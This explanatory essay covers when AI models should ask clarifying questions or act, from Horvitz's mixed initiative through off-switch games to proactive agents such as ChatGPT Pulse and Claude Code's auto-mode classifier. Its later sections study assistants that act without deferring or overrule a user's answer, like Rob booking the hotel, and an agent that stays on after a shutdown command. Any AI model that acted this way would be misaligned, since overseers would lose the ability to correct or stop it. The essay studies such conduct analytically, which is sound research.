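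The software can also group the readings incorrectly. If it counts "add lunch to the calendar" and "create an appointment" as different goals, it underestimates agreement and the assistant asks too often. It overestimates agreement if it groups a calendar entry with an invitation because both concern lunch.

All the readings may also leave out the same consideration. The user in the earlier example wanted last month's invoices filed, except for one from Harmon that she was disputing. If she hadn't mentioned the dispute, all ten readings would probably have included the Harmon invoice. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that a model can be well calibrated about the possibilities it considers and still have an incomplete view of the task, so low uncertainty doesn't show that it has understood what matters. They report no measurements. Their argument applies equally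 to stated confidence, since a model can't assign a probability to a possibility it hasn't considered.

### Why ratings of single replies discourage questions

A designer can also skip the estimate and train the model to ask when asking leads to a better result. This goes against a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that this method mainly rewards the immediate reply, so models learn to answer directly even when a question would serve the user better.

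For example, a rater might compare two replies to a request for help with an article, one a polished introduction and the other a question about what tone the writer wants. The introduction is useful immediately if its tone is right, but the question can help only later in the conversation, after the rater has given the score. Horvitz's rule weighs the burden of asking against the value of the answer, and the rater sees only the burden.

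CollabLLM, the training method Wu and colleagues developed, scores a reply by what happens next:

1. The model proposes a reply to the conversation so far.
2. A second language model plays the user, who has a goal that the first model can't see, and the two continue for a few more turns.
3. The software scores the resulting conversation. It takes the quality of the final work, subtracts a penalty for length, and adds a rating from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for how engaging the conversation was.
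4. The average score over several simulated continuations becomes the reward for the original reply.
5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an immediate answer leads to correct work in 40 percent of the continuations, with an average length penalty of 0.3 and a rating of 0.4. Its reward is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.5. A question leads to correct work in 70 percent, with a penalty of 0.2 and a rating of 0.6, so its reward is 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.1. If the software scored the work immediately after the reply, the answer would earn 0.4 for quality and the question would earn nothing.

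Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote one immediately, but its function also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The simulated user objected, but the final version was still wrong. The CollabLLM model first asked about the user's preferences, and its function passed all the tests. A judge rated the ordinary model's reply higher for immediate helpfulness, but CollabLLM's question scored much higher when the next two or three turns were taken into account.

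### Does the training produce the right questions?

Wu and colleagues applied their method to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that is now well out of date, and compared the result with the same model given a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. Scores for the finished work were an average of 18.5 percent higher with their method, but some of the baseline scores were low. The share of difficult math problems solved, for example, rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent.

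In the CollabLLM study, 201 people recruited online also wrote a document with one of three assistants. Compared with people who used the original model, those who used the CollabLLM version were 17.6 percent more satisfied and took 10.4 percent less time. They also took 15.6 percent less time than people whose assistant was simply prompted to ask questions. One person complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over," though one user of the CollabLLM version also complained of having to repeat information. The experiment is better evidence than the simulations, because real people had to answer the questions and still finished sooner.

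A separate test shows more clearly how the training changed the model's judgment. Wu and colleagues had trained one version on help with programming, and gave it questions about passages of text, some of them ambiguous:

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 16% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after CollabLLM training | 53% | 28% |

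The trained model missed far fewer ambiguous questions than GPT-4o, but it asked for clarification much more often when it didn't need to. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common ambiguity is. If ten questions in a hundred are ambiguous, the trained model asks about five times when it should and 25 times when it needn't. GPT-4o asks once or twice when it should and about four times when it needn't. Someone who usually writes clear requests might reasonably prefer GPT-4o. The reward for an engaging conversation may have contributed to the needless questions, since a question can seem engaging even if its answer makes no difference.

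This kind of training also never produces a goal probability that a user could inspect or compare with a threshold. The developer fixes the trade-off when choosing the length penalty and the judge. LookOut's users could raise a threshold if they wanted fewer questions, but a user of this model can only ask it to stop, which it may not do.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) describes CLARITI, a model trained to clarify programming tasks by favoring questions that affect the result and that the user can probably answer. It matched OpenAI's GPT-5, scoring 36.8 percent, but asked an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. A simulated user answered all the questions before the work began, so the result doesn't show how well the method would handle a doubt that arises halfway through.

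### What happens when a model answers too early?

A premature answer does more harm if the model keeps relying on it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete task instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. One example is a math problem about Jay, who is making snowballs. The user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready, then adds that he makes 20 an hour, that he needs 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

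The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, all since superseded. Scores averaged 39 percent lower when the instructions came in pieces. With all the pieces in one message, the models scored about 95 percent as high as with the original instructions, so the change in wording explains little of the drop. The models could often still do the tasks, but much less consistently. The gap between a model's better and worse attempts at the same instructions more than doubled.

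Laban and colleagues attribute part of this to premature assumptions. In the programming and math tasks, models scored 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This comparison may exaggerate the effect. A conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so if the researchers measured progress by the turns actually taken, a correct first answer would always fall in the last fifth.

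Another of their tests is more convincing. At the end of some conversations, the user repeated all the instructions in a single message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the reminder and 90.9 when it received the same instructions in one message at the start. The earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, still lowered its score after the reminder. A wrong guess may therefore do damage that the user can't fully repair by supplying the missing fact. In Horvitz's calculation, that lowers the utility of acting on a wrong guess. If that utility falls from 0.2 to 0 in the scheduling example, the threshold for acting instead of asking rises from 0.80 to 0.84.

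The simulated user kept supplying information whether or not the models asked for it, so waiting would have done little harm. But the models weren't told that more was coming, and a real user who gives an incomplete instruction may not realize anything is missing.

Newer models have the same weakness, but the size of the drop varies a lot. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested conversations in which the user added details, revised them and switched between related tasks. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, fell from 99 to 80.5 percent on elementary math after six such changes. On software repairs it fell only from 86 to 80 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86 to 84. These drops aren't directly comparable with the 39 percent from 2025 because the users also changed their minds. Adding a search system to supply relevant text doesn't seem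 to solve the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that models did worse over several turns with or without one.

### How often do models notice that something is missing?

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested both whether models fail to ask necessary questions and whether they ask needless ones. They took 500 reports of software problems that people had judged complete enough to work from, and had GPT-4o write a shorter version of each that left out much of the detail. The models received either the full report or the short one and could ask questions before trying to fix the problem. A model should ask questions about the short reports but not about the full ones.

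The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. The neutral version told the model that it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that asking was critical to success:

| Model | Missed, neutral instructions | Needless, neutral instructions | Missed, strong encouragement | Needless, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
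| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

"Missed" is the share of short reports about which the model asked nothing, and "needless" is the share of full reports about which it asked something. With strong encouragement, Llama asked about nearly every report, so it caught the short ones without telling them apart from the full ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. This would happen if the instructions lowered the threshold for asking without improving the model's estimate of whether it needed to ask. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds. The models in this test and in the CollabLLM comparison have all been superseded, so neither gives a reliable rate of needless questions for current assistants.

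The short reports should have been fairly easy to tell from the full ones, because they lacked the code and error messages that made the full ones look complete. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that reports that are unclear in real life contain more technical detail than the short versions in their study. Such a report can look complete and still lack an essential fact, so models may well overlook the gap more often.

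In another part of the study, the researchers required the models to ask questions. GPT-4o played the user, answered from the full report, and said when it didn't have the information. The answers raised the share of problems solved by up to 74 percent compared with working from the short report alone. With these answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its performance with the full report, while Llama reached only 54 percent. So answers can restore much of the performance lost to an unclear request, if the model uses them well. A real user might be less patient or might not know the answer.

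Asking more questions didn't reliably help. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but by one measure they gained nearly the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models usually searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. This is sensible, because asking adds little when the assistant can easily look up the answer. It also means that a later question doesn't necessarily show that the model was slow to notice a problem.

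Models released since then differ just as widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three of them on office tasks with incomplete instructions, giving each model 100 sessions and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. The tasks came from the benchmark *LHAW* (2026), which also measures how much each question improves the result, so a model can't get a good score just by asking a lot. Newer models have replaced these three as well.

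An assistant can reasonably respond to an unclear request by asking a question or by stating an assumption and continuing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI systems that write research reports, distinguishes systems that do each of these from systems that show no sign of noticing a gap. A stated assumption takes less of the user's time than a question, and she can correct it if she reads it. It is a good choice when a wrong guess wastes only a few minutes, but not when the assistant is about to send an email.

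### The missing information that models rarely ask about

The most recent test, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares different kinds of missing information. It uses 48 computer tasks, rewritten so that the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the restrictions (what the assistant may do or look at) were either ambiguous or absent. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were tested in four harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and manages what the model can see.

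On the unclear tasks, the models asked in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs in three of the harnesses, but in 26.6 percent in the fourth, NullClaw. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model. Saying that a particular model asks too little may therefore be misleading, because the same model can behave quite differently in another company's product.

Nobody answered the questions. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues took every run in which the model asked and replaced its result with the average result for the same task with full instructions:

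| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Finished it within the restrictions | Estimate if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal absent | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context absent | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
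| Restrictions absent | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing, where the estimated success rate nearly triples. Some of the runs in that row were unfinished because the model had rightly stopped to ask. The estimates are probably somewhat too high, since they assume that one question would have gotten the user to give complete instructions.

The gains elsewhere were small mostly because the models seldom asked. Assuming that runs with questions would have gone about as well as the average run with full instructions, the models asked in roughly a third of runs when the goal was missing, but in only about one in twenty when the restrictions were missing. A request with no goal is obviously incomplete, but one with no restrictions looks normal, so nothing prompts the model to ask. It then finishes the work as often as it does with full instructions,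 but in every finished run it had done something the user would have forbidden.

Users often leave out rules, in many cases because they seem obvious, as Kaur and colleagues' argument would predict. It is a little harsh to blame a model for breaking a rule it was never given, but neither stated confidence nor agreement among readings is likely to reveal a restriction the model hasn't considered. A list of permitted actions, like the one Tang and colleagues propose, would help more. Before opening a file of passwords, for example, the assistant could check whether the user had allowed it, without first having to detect that its instructions were incomplete.

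## Who decides what a mistake costs, and can goals be known in advance?

An assistant's developer decides how bad a mistake is, unless users set the utilities themselves. An assistant can often estimate a user's goal in advance for a small, familiar task such as making an appointment, but this is much harder when users work out what they want as they go. Horvitz's rule requires a utility for every outcome and a probability for every goal, so it is hard to apply when nobody can supply them.

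### Who sets the utilities?

Horvitz explains that LookOut came with default utilities. Anyone who didn't change its settings therefore relied on Microsoft's judgment of how much an unwanted window would bother them.

Few people could say what six different outcomes are worth to them, but a designer can ask how many questions they would answer to avoid one mistake. *PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that work alongside people, divides the burden of asking by the harm of an error. The robot asks when its estimated probability that it should ask is higher than that ratio. Someone who would answer up to 20 questions would set the ratio at 1/20, so the robot would ask when the probability was above 5 percent. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instead examines training assistants to work within the amount of effort users choose to put in.

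A user may also have several aims that she can't reduce to one number. If one calendar service is faster and another is more private, neither ranks above the other in the model from *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025). An assistant can rule out a service that is both slower and less private than another, but it can't choose between the faster service and the more private one until someone decides how much privacy matters.

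The provider's interests can differ from the user's. Suppose a provider charges for each completed task and adds 0.1 to the utility of acting in the scheduling example. The threshold for acting instead of asking then falls from 0.80 to 0.67. At a goal probability of 0.7, the assistant makes the appointment, which is worth 0.76 to the user, although asking would have been worth 0.835. She loses less than 0.1 each time and would probably never notice. If the provider prefers long conversations and adds 0.1 to the utility of asking, the assistant asks when the goal probability is between 0.15 and 0.93 instead of between 0.31 and 0.80.

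These bonuses are invented and aren't evidence that any provider does this. But the reward in CollabLLM, the training method that taught a model to ask more questions, included a rating for how engaging the conversation was.

An assistant could also change what its user wants. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that social media algorithms designed to maximize engagement have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. Letting users set the utilities wouldn't prevent this, because users would choose them based on their new preferences.

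A mistake may also harm people outside the conversation. Suppose making an appointment also sends invitations to five colleagues, and each unwanted invitation reduces its recipient's utility by 0.1. An unwanted appointment still has a utility of 0.2 for the user, but the total is −0.3 when the colleagues' losses are included. The threshold for acting instead of asking then rises from 0.80 to 0.88.

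*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes roles that help describe these conflicts. An agent's owner keeps it running and can shut it down, while its principal is the person or organization it acts for. When a software vendor owns an agent that acts for a customer, this distinction makes it easier to say that the customer's utilities should count, not the vendor's. It helps less in an office where the employer is the principal and an employee gets the interruptions. The other two roles are the user and the person who assigns a task, so the colleague who gets the unwanted invitation doesn't fit any of the four.

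The best reply is Horvitz's point that any threshold already implies utilities. If they are explicit, people can at least argue about them. This is a good defense of LookOut, whose users could change the numbers, but a weak one for a language model whose trade-offs come from its training, because users can't take the responsibility Shneiderman wanted them to have for a choice they can't see.

### What if a mistake is very serious?

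An unwanted calendar window wastes a few seconds. Suppose that the unwanted action instead sends a confidential contract to the wrong client, and that its utility is −50 rather than 0.2. With the other utilities unchanged, the expected utilities of acting and asking are:

EU(act) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−50) = 51p − 50

EU(ask) = 0.8 + 0.05p

These are equal when 50.95p = 50.8, so the threshold for acting rises from 0.80 to 0.997.

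Horvitz's utilities run from 0 to 1, so −50 is outside his scale, but a designer can add 50 to every utility and divide by 51 without changing the thresholds. Sending the contract to the wrong client is then worth 0, and asking is worth 0.997 if the user wants the contract sent and 0.996 if she doesn't. Probably no one could choose between those two numbers with much confidence.

The probability has to be just as precise. If the assistant estimates it at 0.999, acting seems to be worth 0.95 and asking 0.85, so the assistant sends the contract. But if the true probability is 0.99, acting is worth only 0.49, and at 0.98 it is worth slightly less than zero. An error of one or two percentage points therefore reverses the decision, though it would not change the decision about the lunch appointment at this level of confidence.

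Calibration at this level is hard to check. A designer would need about 1,000 similar cases without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the true probability was above 0.997. Comparing repeated readings of the request doesn't solve the problem either. If a model gives the same reading 99 percent of the time, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 readings will all agree, making the estimate 1.0 instead of 0.99.

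One reply is to make the action reversible: the assistant could hold the contract for a few minutes so the user can cancel. If she catches nine mistakes out of ten, and each one she catches is worth 0.2, an unwanted action is worth −4.82 on average and the threshold falls to 0.974. If she catches 99 out of 100, it falls to 0.88. A cancel button therefore lowers the threshold substantially only if users almost always catch mistakes in time.

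REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), includes the benefit of later corrections in the value of acting. It estimates how much better a second attempt would be after the user's correction, then subtracts the burden of making that correction. In a test where users could easily correct an answer, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. That makes sense for a misfiled invoice, but a correction helps little once the wrong client has read a contract.

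The assistant also has to become unsure early enough, because a warning is useful only while recovery is still possible. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists this timing as a requirement separate from calibration. Kaur and colleagues point out that acting can also destroy the evidence of a mistake. If an assistant deletes an invoice because it looks like a duplicate, the user may never discover that the two invoices were different.

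Kaur and colleagues also borrow a model of initiative from research on employees. In this model, strict rules govern an employee's central duties because mistakes there threaten safety or coordination. Employees may use their own judgment in the area around those duties because others can correct their missteps. Beyond that area, they exceed their authority. Applying the model to an assistant would mean deciding which areas are safe for initiative before calculating anything.

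A designer might instead have the assistant give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify. But Neth notes that such agents sometimes prefer to avoid information, because they also give extra weight to the risk that it will mislead them. Making an assistant more cautious in this way could therefore lead it to ask fewer questions.

A fixed prohibition does not require precise probabilities, because it applies no matter how sure the assistant is. Tang and colleagues' check on authorized scope works this way.

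Prohibitions also have drawbacks. Almost any action has some small chance of causing serious harm, so a rule against every such action would stop the assistant from doing almost anything. The rule has to cover specific kinds of action, such as sending contracts, and it will sometimes block a useful one. If a client needs a signed contract by noon and the user is on a plane, the assistant will miss the deadline. Someone also has to think of the rule beforehand.

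Still, missing an occasional deadline is usually better than relying on a probability that nobody can check. It seems sensible to require approval for actions that are serious and hard to reverse, and to use the expected-utility calculation for the many smaller choices where an error of a few percentage points does little damage.

### Do people know their goals before they start?

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987, expanded in 2007 as *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, argued that plans are one of the resources people use when they act but don't determine what they do. Her example is someone about to canoe through rapids, who may plan a route between the rocks but then has to respond to the current. The plan is useful because it puts the canoe in a good position to start, even if the canoeist soon abandons it.

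Suchman based her argument partly on recordings of people using a photocopier with a computerized help system. The system compared what users did with a plan that its designers had written for the job. It could detect only actions that changed the state of the machine, such as pressing a button. It couldn't hear users discussing what an instruction meant, so they could misunderstand the instruction and take many wrong steps before either they or the system detected a problem.

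People can form goals while they work, which is a serious objection to the goal probability, p(G|E). Suppose someone starts to sort her invoices by client, notices that one project involved three clients, and decides to sort by project instead. An assistant could hardly have estimated at the start how likely she was to want them sorted by project, because she hadn't yet formed that goal.

In the later book, Suchman also criticized the idea of the software agent as a personal assistant, capable enough to act alone but serving only its user's interests. She compared this ideal with older ideals of servants and office staff, and argued that it obscures the human work that good service depends on. Negroponte's butler is a clear example. A real butler knows when to disturb his employer partly because he can talk to the callers and the rest of the household, while an agent that learns from clicks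 has much less information. Her criticism weakens the comparison with a human assistant that Negroponte and Maes both relied on, though it doesn't show that such an agent is useless.

The best reply is that mixed initiative was designed for changing goals. LookOut's draft appointment, for example, serves much the same purpose as the canoeist's route. It gives the user a starting point that she can change when she sees that Thursday is already full.

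The interface handles changing goals better than the mathematics does. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' formal model, the user has one fixed intention, and each message gives the assistant more evidence of what it is. Suppose the two ways of sorting the invoices start out equally likely. The user's early messages favor sorting by client at odds of nine to one, and a later message favors sorting by project at four to one. Multiplying the odds gives nine to four in favor of client, so the assistant still puts the probability of sorting by client at 69 percent, although she has changed her mind. The formal model cannot represent that change, but in practice REVOIR's language model might recognize it, because it can propose new intentions after each message and drop old ones.

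Kaur and colleagues add that users may not know what they need to know. They say mixed initiative helps people express wishes they hadn't put into words, but usually leaves the definition of the task unquestioned. Suppose someone asks an assistant to file invoices for her taxes and doesn't know that purchases made abroad need a separate form. The assistant could reasonably ask whether to file them by client or by date. Her answer could remove all its uncertainty about what she wants, but she would still submit her taxes without the form.

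The formula can handle this case once the assistant has identified the form. If there is a 5 percent chance that the user needs it, and knowing about it would then be worth 5 points, mentioning it is worth 0.25 points on average, which is more than the 0.1 she might lose by reading an extra sentence. A language model may well have information about such a form that its user lacks, which gives it an advantage over LookOut. But the formula can't identify the form for the model, and if the model mentioned every remote possibility, the user would have trouble finding the useful ones. Kaur and colleagues therefore want limits on when and how strongly an assistant raises such gaps in the user's knowledge.

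### What if the assistant is wrong about what the user values?

An assistant may know which action a user has in mind and still misjudge how good the result would be for her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied whether a machine in this position would have a reason to let a human stop it. Their model is an assistance game, in which the human and the assistant both aim to maximize the human's utility, but only the human knows what that utility is.

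The assistant can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide, which is called deferring. Suppose an action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4:

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Dropping the action is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a well-informed human approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

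Deferring is therefore 4 points better than acting. Asking a question gives the same result if asking loses no points, the answer is correct and the assistant follows it. The 4 points are the value of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. An assistant that is unsure what the human values, and expects her to choose well, has no reason to bypass her.

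The result depends on the human losing nothing by answering. If she loses 1 point by considering the proposal, deferring is worth 5 points and is still the best choice. If she loses more than 4, acting without asking is better. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) describe a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would need so much attention that it would be almost useless.

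Human error weakens the case for deferring too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. The next table uses the same payoffs of +10 and −10, and supposes that the human makes the wrong choice at a fixed rate:

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer, human never wrong | Defer, human wrong 10% of the time | Defer, human wrong 20% of the time |
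|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 7.9 |

With these payoffs, deferring is better only if the human would be wrong less often than the assistant. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives the general rule that a model should defer when its expected loss is greater than the human expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Even a very unsure assistant may therefore have no reason to ask a person who knows less than it does.

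The assistant makes this comparison using its own probabilities, so overconfidence is especially harmful. Suppose the true probability that the action is good is 0.6, but the assistant estimates it at 0.99. It then expects to gain only 0.1 by deferring. If asking a question reduces the value by 0.5, the assistant acts without asking. Acting is worth 2 on average, while deferring would have been worth 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In an example from Freedman and Gleave's post, an AI is convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may conclude that she still prefers vanilla but is reluctant to admit to such a plain taste.

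Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations to test the effect of ignoring uncertainty. In each, a program learned a simulated person's utilities from 30 comparisons, some of them mistaken. A version that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Three versions that also tracked the estimate's uncertainty sometimes deferred, and differed little from one another. This suggests that even a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none, at least when the program chooses by expected utility.

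REVOIR applies assistance games to language models. In a household planning test with simulated users, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than always asking, so part of the gain came from choosing when to ask. But REVOIR uses a language model to estimate how well each action would suit each possible intention. If those estimates are wrong about what people value, its estimate of how much it could learn by asking them will also be wrong.

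Deferring can also go wrong when the human is perfectly rational but lacks information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

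| The user's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers without describing the code, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the code for version 1.0 immediately and defers only with the riskier code for version 2.0. So an assistant that is trying to help has a reason to bypass the user sometimes.

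The best solution is to tell her which code it is. She can then approve only when the versions match, for an average of 2, and the assistant can always defer. A request for approval should therefore include what the assistant knows that the user doesn't, so "Run this code?" isn't enough. However, Garber and colleagues also show that when communication is limited, increasing it can make the assistant defer less often.

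In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents still defer to humans when several agents interact. If two people's assistants are both trying to book the last free appointment, for example, the one that waits for approval may lose it.

The most troubling case is an assistant that asks and then overrules the answer. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking immediately is worth 40 and deferring to her is worth 40.5. Neth then supposes that Rob might mishear her. If it mishears one answer in ten, deferring to whatever it hears is worth only 36.4. Rob could instead ask and treat the answer as evidence. After an apparent "no", the chance that Alice wants the hotel falls from 90 to 50 percent, but booking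 it is still worth 20 on average, so Rob would book it anyway.

An assistant that asks the user and one that defers to the user will act the same way if the user's answers are reliable. If they aren't, only the assistant that asks can overrule the user. Rob's calculation is correct if its probabilities are, but Alice can't check them. People in Oh and colleagues' study also lost trust in an assistant that ignored an instruction, even when its work turned out well. Rob can ask again if it is unsure what it heard.

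Ryan Carey made a related argument about shutdown commands in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. Carey wanted people to be able to redirect a system even if its code contained errors. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, obedience should depend on something like one small, verified module being correct rather than on all of the system's beliefs about what people value. The case for fixed prohibitions is the same, since a simple rule can still work when the probabilities are wrong.

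Such a rule needs to distinguish between refusing one proposal and stopping the assistant altogether. Freedman and Gleave show why with a game of 100 rounds, in which one action is worth −1 and another +1. If the assistant proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut off, the assistant does better by staying on and proposing the good one. They solve this by letting the human reply "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the assistant running. If she says "shut off" when she could have said "wait", the assistant no longer has a reason to think she would welcome another suggestion.

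## How much do current assistants do without being asked?

By the end of 2026, the newest personal assistants checked email and calendars unprompted and messaged their users first, but usually needed approval to message other people or spend money. Coding assistants mostly waited for a task, then took many steps that nobody had specified.

An assistant can take initiative in two ways. It can start work that its user didn't request, such as drafting a reminder when a client hasn't paid an invoice. It can also add a step to a job she did request, such as deleting two invoices that look like duplicates when she only asked it to file last month's invoices. An unwanted reminder wastes a little attention, but the user can see it. She may never notice the deletions, because she has already approved the job and has no particular reason to check each step.

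### Assistants that write first

ChatGPT Pulse was an early product of the first kind. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reported that OpenAI released it to some paying customers that September and that it gave them five to ten cards of news and research a day. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, Pulse did the research overnight, using the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback. Someone who had asked about her urban garden might wake up to a comparison of tomato varieties for small spaces. Users could rate the cards or, before 10 p.m., request something specific for the next morning. Pulse read their email and calendars only if they turned that on.

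OpenAI retired Pulse and told users to schedule a daily briefing instead, even though the worst Pulse could do was show someone a card that wasn't worth reading. The company said it had learned that proactive features are most useful when they are personal, lead to action and let the user direct them. It gave no usage figures, so it is hard to tell how many people ignored the cards. The participants in Oh and colleagues' study overwhelmingly accepted help prepared overnight, but that help was work they needed done, whereas Pulse mostly gave people more to read.

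A scheduled briefing returns some of the initiative to the user, who decides whether and when to have one, while the assistant decides only what goes in it. The Decoder's *Claude's Cowork desktop app now runs scheduled tasks* describes a similar Anthropic feature that can also update a spreadsheet every week. Ferreira would call such systems reactive, because a request, schedule or outside event still has to start them. He reserves "proactive" for an agent that keeps observing and decides for itself whether anything needs doing.

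OpenAI moved closer to that when it launched dots on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as always-on agents that keep working between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the price of a television drops by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot notices the drop, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

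The refund request is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, because the computer carries out its suggestion only if the user approves. But the ladder doesn't measure the dot's earlier decision to watch the price and look up the policy.

Anthropic announced a rival, Claude Duet, on October 21. Duet sends users a briefing each morning and contacts them during the day if something seems to need their attention. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* quotes the company as saying that Duet checks connected accounts every few hours because constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster. Checks that find nothing still use some of that allowance, so how soon a user hears about an urgent email depends partly on the price of computing. According to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*, Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can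 misjudge urgency.

The same report says that Meta's agent, Muse, drew millions of downloads. The downloads show that people are willing to try these products, but not whether they value the unrequested help or mainly want an agent that will book a table when told to.

### Which steps need approval?

The second kind of initiative is easiest to see in coding agents, because their users can choose how many steps to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running a command or modifying a file. Users could also approve a class of commands in advance or turn the prompts off. Auto mode, added later, uses a classifier, rather than the user, to check each action.

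| Setting in Claude Code | What the user approves | Level on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Each command or file change | 5 |
| Allow-rules | Everything outside the classes she has allowed, such as commands that run Python | 7 or 8 for allowed classes, 5 for the rest |
| Auto mode | Occasional actions, usually after the classifier has blocked something | 7 or 8 for most steps, 5 for the exceptions |
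| Bypass permissions | Nothing | 7 or 8 |

An agent rates a 7 if it reports each step and an 8 if it leaves the user to check what it did. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two modes, Auto-review and Full Access, that roughly match the last two rows.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval.

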